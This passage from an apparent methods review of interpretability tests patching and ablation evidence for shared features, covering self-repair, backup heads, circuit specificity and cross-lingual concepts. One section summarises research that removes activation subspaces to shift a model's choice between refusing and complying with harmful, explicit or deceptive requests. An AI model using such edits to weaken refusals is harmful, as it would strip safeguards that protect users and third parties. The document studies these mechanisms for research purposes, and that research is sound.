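The numbers aligned much as the symmetry predicts. Learning addition twice under different names made almost no difference, so extra training alone was not the cause. Subtraction aligned only zero. The researchers also obtained the same effect without a new operation by making each language use the same vectors for a number as an input and as an answer, which forces $\sigma=\tau$ and so $\delta=0$. The most common cross-readout for zero was then zero in 35 of 40 cases, compared with 1 of 40 before.

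Adding max raised the cosine from 0.015 to 0.843, but the cross-ablation damage at the end barely changed, going from 0.989 to 0.979. Joint ablation can therefore show that two conditions depend on the same subspace, but not that they use the same code within it.

The results for the models with max need a little more caution. Removing random subspaces at the end lowered their performance by 0.234, with a standard deviation of 0.214, so some of these models were fragile to almost any edit. They were also harder to train. It took 72 runs to get 20 that passed the 98% threshold, although most of the rejected models missed it narrowly.

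### Why cross-readout is not a patch

Cross-readout resembles a transfer test because it checks whether one language's output layer can decode a value computed in the other. It runs a problem in the first language and checks whether the right answer scores highest among the second language's number tokens. But it moves no activation into a run on the second language, so there is no competing answer to override. It also tests only the last step of the computation, so it cannot show whether the second language's earlier steps could use the value.

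Cross-readout can also fail for reasons that a patch would avoid. The cosine of 0.843 with max is for activations with each language's mean subtracted, while cross-readout uses the whole activation, including whatever marks it as belonging to the first language. This constant part may favour some of the second language's tokens over others, which could be one reason the right answer came first only 12.5% of the time. A patch that transfers the difference between two answers would exclude the constant part.

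In another experiment, closer to practical use, Riemenschneider and Frank kept the network fixed, trained a linear classifier on one language to detect sums equal to 1, and applied it to the other language. Its accuracy was 0.502, no better than guessing, in models trained on addition alone, and 0.735 in models that had also learned max. Someone who relied on the cross-ablation result to monitor both languages with one classifier would therefore have failed on the other language in the addition-only models.

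For the models trained on addition alone, these results predict that subspace reuse will work, because the donor and recipient inputs are in the same language and the reused subspace contains their answers. They also predict that inserting a value from the other language will change the answer, but usually to the wrong number.

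## When ablation damage is missing, general or unequal

In the bilingual model, removing either language's subspace ruined the answers in both languages. Results from large pretrained models are often harder to interpret, because removing the proposed shared feature may do almost no damage, harm unrelated tasks as well, or harm one condition far more than the other.

### Why removing a feature may do little damage

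After an ablation, later parts of a network can partly make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model on prompts that asked for facts. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often added more to the answer's score, and late MLPs that normally lowered that score lowered it less. For middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

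Self-repair varies too widely between heads and between tokens for that figure to serve as a general correction factor. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is what the head's own output adds to that logit. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The repair sometimes exceeded the original effect. Some of it came from the final normalisation rather than from other heads or MLPs. Ablating a head tends to shorten the activation, so the normalisation scales up everything that is left, which offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

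Newer measurements suggest that the network's response is often in place before the ablation. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They varied these neurons along their dose scale, on which +1 is the normal signal and 0 removes the difference between true and false. At each dose $\lambda$, they measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution depended reliably on the dose and roughly followed a straight line:

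$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 units. For example, a hypothetical unit with $E_0 = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$ contributes −1.0 in the ordinary run and +0.5 when the signal is gone. The unit follows the same rule throughout, but someone who saw only these two end points might conclude that a backup had switched on. In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the later units' response. The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, but seven of the ten heads the team could test in GPT-2 small's two-name task behaved the same way.

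A small loss means different things depending on whether the other component is a brake or a spare copy. Suppose a feature adds 1 to an answer's logit. A brake subtracts 0.7 in response, so the feature's net contribution in the ordinary run is only 0.3. A spare copy contributes nothing while the feature is present and adds 1 when it is missing. The losses are then:

| Other component | Feature removed | Other component removed | Both removed |
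|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.3 | −0.7 (the answer gains) | 0.3 |
| Spare copy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The small loss seen with a brake correctly measures how much the answer depended on the feature, but when a spare copy takes over, the loss is zero even though the answer depended entirely on the feature before the ablation.

### Testing combinations

Removing two components together can reveal a spare copy that separate removals miss. If $D$ is the damage, the interaction between components $P$ and $Q$ is

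$$D(P,Q)-D(P)-D(Q).$$

In the table, the interaction is 1 for the spare copy but also 0.7 for the brake, so the researcher should report all three measurements, not just the interaction.

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence in the two-name task, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution, already 0.57 before the ablation, rose to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

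To check that the backups' response caused the repair, the researchers removed the main heads again but held the backups at their ordinary outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57 logits. This test is useful because a component's contribution could rise as a side effect that something else cancels.

Ablating components one at a time may not find unknown backups. The paper proves that a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects. Its method therefore measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations, compared with 10,296 for testing every pair of the 144 heads.

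The method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time. The control started from other sets of three heads that lay at similar depths and did similar damage when ablated. The score then fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to just any disturbance of that size.

### Fifteen features and a 98% success rate

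*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested whether GPT-2 small needs the features that identify names in the same task. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on activations at the last position in layer 9, using prompts with 16 possible names. For every name, he found a feature that was much more active when that name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. Removing the fifteen most selective features together left 98.4% of answers correct.

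The logits show that the model was using these features. Removing one of the top ten lowered the right name's lead by an average of 0.67 logits when the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. The drop was rarely enough to change the answer, because the right name usually started about 3.7 logits ahead, making it about 40 times as probable as the other name.

The number fifteen also makes the test sound more severe than it was. Each of the top ten features belongs to a different name, so removing all ten usually takes away at most one feature that matters for a given prompt. If every name is the answer equally often, the expected average loss is

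$$0.67\times\frac{10}{16}\approx 0.42,$$

close to the observed fall from 3.71 to 3.32. Removing five more features made no further difference. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways, which is plausible, but this experiment did not remove several copies of the same name. A stronger test would remove everything that identifies Mary, including any copies in other layers, on prompts whose answer is Mary.

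A feature can also be equally active in two conditions but matter less in one of them. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features remained strongly active, but the average loss from removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. So similar activity in text and images would not guarantee similar damage from ablation.

Munigety calls the features "contributory rather than necessary", and the same distinction applies to claims about sharing. If removing a text subspace from image runs lowers the correct number's logit by more than the controls do, but no answers change, the researcher can claim that image runs use the subspace, but not that it is necessary. If the logits also stay the same, the researcher can safely conclude only that the model can still process these inputs when this subspace alone is removed. After checking for incomplete erasure, the researcher can look for components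 whose effect grows once the subspace is removed, then remove them along with it, testing text and images separately.

### When the damage is not specific to the feature

Suppose that removing a subspace ruins arithmetic in both text and images. The subspace may carry numbers, but the model would also fail at both tasks if it needed the subspace for almost everything. Comparing the damage with that from removing random subspaces can't distinguish these explanations, because most random subspaces are less important to the model in general. The researcher also needs to test a third task that should survive the removal if the subspace carries only numbers.

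*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* shows how often this control can change the conclusion. It compared six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, it selected the 10% of parts that two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, scored as most important. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples.

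Let $\Delta_A(S)$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ after removing a set of parts $S$, and let $S_A$ be the circuit for $A$. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A(S_A)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A(S_B).$$

The table compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five tasks' circuits. It also gives consistency, the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the whole task's circuit.

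| Parts | Method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit did clearly more damage than removing the same number of random parts of the same type, so these circuits would have passed an ordinary test of necessity. But removing another task's circuit usually did about as much damage. Neuron circuits were much more specific, although few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

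One reason is that the circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLPs. EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of the two. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. If text and image circuits share many heads and MLPs, that is therefore weak evidence of a shared feature, unless they overlap more than circuits for unrelated tasks do.

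The researchers also split pairs of circuits into a shared core and the parts found in only one of them, using only heads and MLPs that appeared in every example. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so these parts are a better candidate for a mechanism specific to addition than the rest of the circuit.

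### Nine features and a control that leaves a gap

Ablating the right features can do very large damage. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied a task in which the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, for example "produce" and "smell" with "find". Gemma-2-2B then had to give the right label for a new list that mixed the trigger words with distractors.

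The team selected autoencoder features that were active in at least 90% of the examples. On problems the model had answered correctly, removing nine of these features at the last position cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active. Accuracy then averaged 93.6%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so the general disturbance from removing nine active features cannot explain the drop.

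The result depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. The 18.4% figure came from an autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of features active for each input. With an older type of autoencoder, the same selection rule yielded 25 features, and removing them left accuracy at 76.5%.

A third task is a separate control from random features, because it can show whether removing the nine features damages more than the choice of labels. The same autoencoder gave five features for a task that involved copying words from the prompt. Hoang and colleagues report an overlap of 0.40 between the two sets, meaning they share four features. Removing the five copying features cut accuracy on copying to 65.1%, so removing the nine, which include four of those five, would probably damage copying too. The nine features matter for choosing labels, but there is no evidence that they matter only for that.

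The team chose features that were active in nearly every example, whatever the answer, so the features may encode that the prompt requires looking something up rather than which label is correct. Similarly, a number subspace may include directions that encode only that the prompt requires a number.

For text and images, the researcher needs to test at least one other task in each format. Suppose removing the subspace lowers accuracy by 0.60 on typed sums and 0.55 on pictured sums. If accuracy on questions about colours falls by 0.50 in both formats, most of the damage could be general. If it falls by only 0.05, the damage is much more specific to sums. The colour questions should be about as easy to disrupt as the sums. The researcher can check this with random edits large enough to lower accuracy on both tasks. Otherwise, accuracy on the colour questions may stay high only because they are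 easy.

The best third task also depends on how narrow the claim is. Copying a number should survive the ablation if the feature is supposed to represent only the results of calculations, but not if it is supposed to represent numbers in general. Ordinary text gives a broader check. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the main heads and the documented backups changed predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.09. When the backups were left in place and the eight heads ranked just below the method's top eight were removed with the main heads instead, the divergence was 0.86.

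If the third task fails as badly as arithmetic does in the two formats, the researcher can still claim that both formats need something in the removed subspace, but not that they share the proposed feature. The next step is to find the directions that the third task needs and ablate only the rest of the subspace. If arithmetic still fails in both formats while the third task recovers, the case for a specific shared feature is much stronger.

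### When one condition suffers more

Cross-ablation can also damage one condition much more than the other. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) found this when studying how language models refuse requests (*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*). Their main experiment used five kinds of request, including harmful, sexually explicit and deceptive ones. For each kind, they took the differences between the model's activations when the prompt told it to comply and when the prompt told it to refuse. They used the two leading directions of these differences as the subspace for that kind of request.

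They then removed one subspace at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for "REFUSE" over "COMPLY". In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly changed this preference on explicit and harmful requests, but removing the subspace for either of those had little effect on deceptive requests.

The researchers relate the results to two geometric measures. The first is the overlap between two subspaces, again calculated as the average squared cosine, which is the same whichever subspace comes first. The second is how close the removed subspace is to a decision subspace, which contains the directions most strongly correlated with the choice between refusing and complying.

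A simple case shows how closeness to the decision can make the damage unequal. Let the activations for A and B lie along unit directions $a$ and $b$, with equal lengths, and let the output depend only on a decision direction $w$:

$$x_A=10a,\qquad x_B=10b,\qquad m(x)=w^\top x.$$

Removing $a$ from B changes the margin $m$ by $-10(w^\top a)(a^\top b)$, while removing $b$ from A changes it by $-10(w^\top b)(a^\top b)$. The overlap term $a^\top b$ is the same in both, but the other term depends on which direction is removed. With $a^\top b=0.6$, $w^\top a=0.9$ and $w^\top b=0.3$, the margins are:

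| Direction removed | A's margin | B's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| $a$ | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| $b$ | 7.2 | 0.0 |

Removing A's direction reverses B's answer, but removing B's direction leaves A's answer intact. B starts with a much smaller margin, so its answer is easier to reverse.

Evidence from real models only partly supports this explanation. In the smaller Gemma and Llama models, subspaces closer to the decision tended to have larger effects on other kinds of request, especially when the overlap was high. The relationship was weaker in Mistral. In one of the paper's analyses of larger models, stronger effects were associated with subspaces further from the decision. Overlap was also a poor predictor, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.43 in the three smaller models.

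General damage is also a problem in this experiment. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a subspace changed the preference by an average of 5.03 for its own kind of request and 4.73 for the others. Random subspaces had an average effect of only 0.025, but two random directions contain very little of an activation. The researchers excluded the decision directions when they calculated overlap, but not when they removed the subspaces. Much of the effect on other requests could therefore come from damage to the shared choice between refusing and complying.

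Removing larger subspaces was less selective. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, expanding each subspace from two directions to three barely changed the effect on its own kind of request, from 4.3 to 4.2, but raised the effect on the other kinds from 3.8 to 5.1.

### Shared and private directions

To find out which directions caused the damage to other requests, Sharma and colleagues divided pairs of subspaces into shared and private parts. They matched each direction in one subspace with the closest available direction in the other. If the two were at most 60 degrees apart, they counted the direction halfway between them as shared. They then removed the shared directions from each subspace and treated what remained as private. Ablating the shared part changed refusal for both kinds of request, while ablating a private part often had a more specific or asymmetric effect.

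The 60-degree limit is generous. Two directions at that angle have a squared cosine of only 0.25, but the direction halfway between them is 30 degrees from each. If each condition's signal lies along its own direction, removing the halfway direction takes away

$$\cos^2 30^\circ = 75\%$$

of both signals. Damage to both conditions can therefore look like evidence for a strongly shared direction when the original directions overlap only modestly. A stricter angle limit reduces this problem, and cross-ablation with the original directions shows how much each condition depends on the other's.

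For numbers, the researcher removes the shared part, the text-only part and the image-only part in turn, and tests each removal on both text and images, which gives six measurements. If the representation is partly shared, the model should fail in both formats without the shared part, while removing the text-only or image-only part should mainly damage that format. If removing the shared part also ruins the model's answers to the colour questions, that part may contain a general output signal instead of a number.

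Unequal damage that exceeds the controls supports a one-way claim, for example that image runs depend on directions found in text. It does not show that text runs depend equally on directions found in images, or that one format controls the other. Before interpreting the difference, the researcher should normalise the damage in each condition and repeat both cross-ablations on problems with similar starting margins. If the damage is still unequal, the researcher should next remove the shared and format-specific parts separately and check for a spare copy of the feature in the less damaged condition.

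## Judging a sharing claim from all the results

The two patches and the two ablations each support a different part of a sharing claim. The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. A test passes if its effect clearly exceeds that of the matched controls. "Damage" means damage from cross-ablation.

| Result | Strongest claim | Leading alternative | Experiment to separate them |
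|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer both ways, damage to both | Both conditions use and need the feature at this site, in the same code | The subspace carries only the word the model is about to write | Ask a question for which the same value calls for a different word |
| Transfer both ways, no damage | Each condition can use the other's value | The patch works through a route the model does not normally use | Patch the whole activation; if that works too, look for a spare copy |
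| Damage to both, no transfer | Both conditions depend on the same subspace | The subspace carries something general, such as "the answer is a number" | Test a third task, then reuse the subspace within each condition |
| Transfer from A to B only | B can use A's value | A could use B's value too, but a second copy or a missing signal blocks the patch | Patch within A, then patch the suspected copy or signal as well |
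| Damage to A only | A needs the subspace | B needs it too, but a spare copy or a larger margin hides the loss | Match the starting margins and remove the spare copy as well |
| None | No claim of sharing at this site | The patch and the ablation missed the feature | Patch and ablate within each condition, then try other layers and a fitted map |

If transfer required a fitted rotation, "the same code" in the first row becomes "the same geometry".

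Suppose that patching a subspace transfers the result 52 between typed and pictured sums, and that removing the subspace makes the model fail at both. The subspace may still carry only the instruction to write "52". To test this, the researcher can ask the model whether the result is even, and patch the subspace from a run whose result is 52 into a run whose result is 31. If the subspace carries the number, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". The patch has to come after the model has computed the result but before it has used the result to determine "yes" or "no".

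The results can also fit more than one row. If values transfer only from A to B but ablation damages both conditions, the researcher can claim that both depend on the subspace and that B can use A's values. A missing measurement is not evidence for or against sharing.

A small experiment will often fail at least one of the four tests even when the feature is shared. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the shared feature's effect and their errors are independent, all four succeed only $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of the time. At 95% each, they all succeed 81% of the time. One failure with a wide interval is therefore weak evidence against sharing. Four successes are very unlikely to be luck, but a single flaw, such as a subspace that carries only the next word, can produce all of them.

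### Concepts shared across languages

Five studies of multilingual models show how to use the table. Dumas and colleagues moved word meanings between translation prompts. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tracked the same effect through a model's training. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues removed features for grammar. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) corrected wrong answers in other languages by patching in English activations. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) swapped feature values between solutions to the same maths problem in different languages.

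| Study | Patched | Removed | Controls | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | Other language pairs into French–Chinese prompts | Nothing | Averages within one language pair; random donor prompts | The reverse patch for the same languages; both ablations |
| Körner and colleagues | Averages over up to 42 language pairs into prompts for English, Russian or Chinese | Nothing | Ordinary translation; English copying; donors from the recipient's own language pair | A score for each direction; both ablations |
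| Brinkmann and colleagues | No donor; one feature set by hand during translation | Multilingual features, scored with probes | Removal of single-language features; probes for other grammatical concepts | Patches from a donor; damage to the model's own output |
| Ravisankar and colleagues | English into other languages | Nothing | Unrelated English questions with the same answer letter | Patches into English; both ablations |
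| Bogdanov and Huang | Feature values between languages, same problem | Nothing | Donors from other problems; shuffled values | Transfer of a new value; a score for each direction; both ablations |

None of the five measured how removing a shared feature damages the model's own answers, so half of the demanding standard is missing throughout.

### What the translation patches show

Dumas and colleagues gave a model a prompt to translate a French word into Chinese, and replaced the French word's activation with a German word's, starting in an early layer. Replacing it that early was almost the same as typing the German word into the prompt, so a model that can translate German into Chinese might give the right answer even if it had a separate code for each language.

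Averaging each concept over five input languages was meant to exclude separate codes, which should have interfered with one another. Translation improved instead, but whether separate codes interfere depends on how later layers read the activation. Suppose that each language $i$ stores the concept along its own direction $u_i$, that these directions are perpendicular, and that later layers simply add up the evidence:

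$$s(h)=\sum_j u_j^\top h.$$

A single donor $h=u_i$ gives a score of 1. The average of $k$ donors gives

$$s\Big(\frac1k\sum_i u_i\Big)=\frac1k\sum_i 1=1.$$

The average works as well as one donor, even though the languages share no direction. It can even work better if some donors carry the wrong meaning, because the others outweigh them in the average. Cross-ablation would distinguish this case from a common code, because removing the French directions from German prompts would not hurt performance.

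The choice of languages also weakens the experiment a little. One of the five donor words was in Chinese, the language of the expected answer, so the average may have partly encoded the answer itself.

Dumas and colleagues found no gain when they averaged over five German–Italian prompts with different examples, so noise unrelated to language does not explain the gain from averaging across languages. But averaging across languages also removes meanings that a word has in only one of them. Körner and colleagues found such cases when native speakers read the model's output. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model sometimes translated it as "avocado", but the averaged patch moved the answer to "attorney", which the dataset counted as correct. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the model picking a different meaning.

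Another experiment by Dumas and colleagues is better evidence that the patch carries a concept. They averaged activations from translation prompts and patched them into prompts that asked for a definition. Measured by sentence similarity, the resulting definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those from ordinary prompts, or closer. The same donor concept can therefore lead to a definition in one prompt and a translated word in another, which is evidence against the leading alternative in the table's first row.

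Körner and colleagues came closest to measuring a native ceiling. They used 256 pairs of concepts and 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. Donors from the recipient's own language pair gave accuracy similar to or lower than that of ordinary translation, especially for languages with little training data. Patching itself can therefore lower accuracy, so ordinary translation is too high a ceiling. But the own-pair donor was a single activation, while the cross-language donor was an average of up to 42 activations, so averaging over as many prompts from the recipient's own pair would give a fairer ceiling.

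The cross-language patches matched or beat ordinary translation at most checkpoints and for most language pairs, from early in training. Spanish words were among the donors for French words, and vice versa, but each language was always averaged with others, so the results do not measure recovery from Spanish alone into French or the reverse. The pattern also depends on the training data. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training corpus was mainly English, donors from prompts that copied an English word generally worked better than averages over other languages.

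### Repairs from English

Ravisankar and colleagues worked with multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. They copied the English activation at the last or second-to-last token into the run in the other language and checked whether the answer became correct. The patch might have carried only the letter of the correct answer, so they also patched from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. Patches from the matching questions corrected more answers than these controls did, mainly in certain middle layers.

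The result belongs in the row for one-way transfer because runs in other languages can use something specific to the question from the English run. The reverse test needs questions that the model gets right in both languages, with donors and recipients that have different answers. Reusing the same questions would not be enough because the French activation comes from a run that failed. If patching it in spoils the English answer, it may simply carry the wrong answer.

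Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that poor alignment with English causes the errors. They also found that wrong answers tended to have representations less similar to the English ones, which fits this explanation. But patching in an activation from a successful run could repair an answer whatever had gone wrong before the patched layer, so the repair does not identify the cause.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which also patches between languages, includes another control that would help here. It patches in the average activation over all the donor prompts, rescaled to the usual length. If an average English activation repaired as many answers as the matching one, the patch would be supplying something general about English prompts rather than the content of the question.

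### Removing grammar features

Of the five groups, only Brinkmann and colleagues removed anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and probes for concepts such as gender, number and tense in up to 23 languages. For each concept and language, they selected the 32 features with the largest effect on the probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages, compared with an average overlap of 13.9% between the multilingual features of different grammatical concepts. Because they chose the features for their effect on the probes, removing the shared ones was bound to hurt the probes, and it did. The comparison with single-language features still shows that the probes rely mostly on shared ones. However, the result does not belong in either of the damage rows, because those concern the model's own behaviour.

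Brinkmann and colleagues set one feature to a multiple of its largest observed value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, gender or number of the translation and rarely changed its other grammatical properties. For some concepts, changing one feature was not enough. The strength required varied by concept and language, and the method sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on the probes had little effect on what the model wrote.

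Setting a feature by hand shows that the same direction can influence several languages, but not that the model can use a value in one language that it computed in another. A researcher could test this with sentences the team already had, such as "The parents near the cars were" and "The parent near the cars was", in their French and German versions. The researcher could copy the number feature's value from a French plural into a German singular and check the German verb, then remove the feature from both languages and check the verbs again.

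Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) leave a similar gap in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They found that features in the middle layers were active across five languages, even in a model trained without English. However, they intervened on features that mark the output language. Those experiments show that the model uses the language features, but not whether two languages need the shared ones.

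### Swapping features without changing the answer

Bogdanov and Huang tested five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on school maths problems in six languages. They kept only problems that a model solved correctly in all six. For two solutions to the same problem, they found the autoencoder features that were active in both, replaced the values in one run with those from the other, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They took a small change as evidence that the features were interchangeable.

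A test that patches between two runs about the same problem includes the equal-value control but not the main experiment. The patch succeeds if the output stays the same, so a feature with no effect on the output would get a perfect score. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* instead combined 30 facts about capitals into 870 ordered pairs. The donor and recipient in each pair had different facts, so a successful patch had to change the answer.

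Two controls partly address this weakness. One takes the values from a different problem, and the other shuffles the donor's values among the shared features. The table gives the KL divergence per swapped feature, multiplied by 1,000, for an ordinary autoencoder.

| Model and layer | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 29 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 25 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
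| Gemma-3-4B, layer 21 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

In Gemma, the values clearly matter, because shuffling them does seven times as much harm. But values from another problem do no more harm than values from the same one, so the shared features seem to carry something common to all solutions near their end. This agrees with Bogdanov and Huang's finding that many of the most consistently shared features respond to the full stop after the answer or to the verb that introduces it. In Qwen and Llama, values from the same problem do somewhat better than both controls, but these comparisons have no intervals.

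The experiment also has no measure of how much disruption is normal within a language. The same-language control swaps a run with itself, so its disruption is zero by construction. Swapping between two different German solutions to the same problem would provide this measure, but the researchers sampled only one solution per language.

For the study's main result, Bogdanov and Huang trained a second autoencoder that also learned to give similar features to the same problem in different languages. It raised the geometric similarity score, CKA, at nearly every layer. The disruption per feature fell at all 25 layers tested in the two Qwen models, but at only 14 of the 53 layers in the other three models, including none of the 16 in Gemma. The language models were unchanged, so a researcher can raise a similarity score by changing only the autoencoder, without making the features any easier to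 exchange between languages.

### What the language studies support together

The best-supported claim is that language models can use activations from prompts in several languages to produce a noun in another language. The translation patches showed this in nine models, including Llama 2 at two sizes, Mistral 7B and EuroLLM. In the table of results, this most closely matches the case where transfer works both ways and the damage is unknown, although no study reports the two directions separately for one pair of languages.

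The other studies cannot supply the missing results. Brinkmann and colleagues removed grammar features, so their results are weak evidence about whether a model needs a shared feature for "book". Ravisankar and colleagues patched information about whole questions, and Bogdanov and Huang mostly found features that mark the end of a solution. A sharing claim requires all four measurements on the same feature, in the same model and at comparable sites.

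The missing ablation would be straightforward to run in Llama 3 8B, one of the models in which the translation patches worked. The researcher would average the activations for each of about 200 French nouns over many prompts, take the leading principal components, and remove them from the activations of German nouns in prompts that ask for Chinese. The removal should cover the same layers as the patch and leave the German mean in place. As a third task, the model could name the language of the German word, which it should still be able to do if the subspace carries only meaning. The researcher would then repeat the test with French and German swapped. If the Chinese translations failed in both cases while the third task still worked, the claim would be much stronger. If the translations did not fail, separate codes that later layers add together would be a serious possibility.

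### Direct answers and written reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model relies on the same features when it answers a question directly as when it writes out its reasoning first. They used five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions on logic, science and arithmetic. In the direct run, the model sees only the question, while in the reasoning run it sees the question followed by reasoning it wrote earlier. They count a feature as shared for a given question if an autoencoder finds it active at the answer position in both runs.

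Necessity and sufficiency need separate checks. Wang and colleagues call their ablation "a necessity test" and report that the shared features are "largely sufficient" to recover the answer. A reader might shorten this to "necessary and sufficient", which sounds like the first row of the table.

The evidence for necessity is fairly good. Removing the shared features substantially lowered the answer's probability in both runs. In the direct run, removing the same number of features active in only one run had almost no effect, even when the edits were similar in size. On the logic questions, the shared features accounted for 96% of the damage from removing every active feature in Qwen3-8B, and 90% in Qwen3-1.7B. Similarity between the two runs was again a poor predictor of the effect of ablation. Questions with above-median similarity had an above-median effect only 54% of the time, compared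 with 50% by chance.

Removing the same number of the strongest features did only slightly more damage than removing the shared ones, so the shared set may matter mainly because it contains the strongest features. A useful control would remove the features that the direct run shares with the reasoning for a different question. If that did as much damage, the result would have little to do with the reasoning for this question.

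The features could also belong to a common output stage. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the reasoning ends with "So, the answer is B", so the features may only help produce "B" in both runs. They report checks against features that only identify the answer and features that are active everywhere. A further test would replace the reasoning with irrelevant text that ends in the same sentence. The ablation also sets the features to zero instead of their mean, so part of the damage may come from the unusual value.

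The evidence for sufficiency concerns something other than transfer. Let $a_{\text{direct}}$ and $a_{\text{reasoning}}$ be the feature activations in the two runs, let $m$ select the shared features, and let $W$ and $b$ turn features back into an activation. In general form, a test that keeps only the shared features in the direct run uses

$$r_{\text{keep}}=b+W(a_{\text{direct}}\odot m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A transfer test changes the direct run's activation $r_{\text{direct}}$ to

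$$r_{\text{transfer}}=r_{\text{direct}}+W\big((a_{\text{reasoning}}-a_{\text{direct}})\odot m\big).$$

The first formula contains no value from the reasoning run, which is used only to help choose which features to keep. If the answer stays the same, the other features at that site aren't needed to produce it, but this doesn't show that either run can use the other's values.

The two tests can disagree even when both runs use the same feature. Suppose one feature carries the answer in both runs. Its value is 2 for answer A and 4 for answer B in the direct run, but 4 for A and 6 for B in the reasoning run. The feature is active in both runs for every question, removing it ruins both answers, and keeping only this feature preserves them. But copying its value for A from the reasoning run into a direct run makes the model answer B. Quirke found a similar disagreement in attention heads, where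 restoring a head's own activation repaired an answer, but copying that activation into another prompt did not transfer the operation.

Patching between the direct and reasoned runs on the same question would not show whether they share a feature either, because Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the two runs give the same answer. A transfer test needs to patch from a reasoned run on one question into a direct run on another question with a different answer. The reverse patch may have a weaker effect even if both runs encode the answer in the same way, because the written reasoning stays in the recipient's prompt and later layers can read the original answer from it.

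According to Wang and colleagues, earlier work by Xi Chen, Plaat and van Stein patched features from reasoning runs into direct runs and measured the gain in the answer's log-probability. That work patched in only one direction and used a separate autoencoder for each kind of run, so the two sets of features did not correspond one to one.

The claim about written reasoning therefore belongs in the third row, because ablation damaged both runs and transfer has not been tested. The results support the claim that both runs depend, at the answer position, on features that are active in both. They do not show that the features have the same meaning in each run, or that the written reasoning describes how the model reaches its direct answer.

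### What to report

A reader can place a sharing claim in the table if the report contains:

- Transfer in both directions, with the same layer, positions and subspaces, and with the lower normalised recovery as the main figure.
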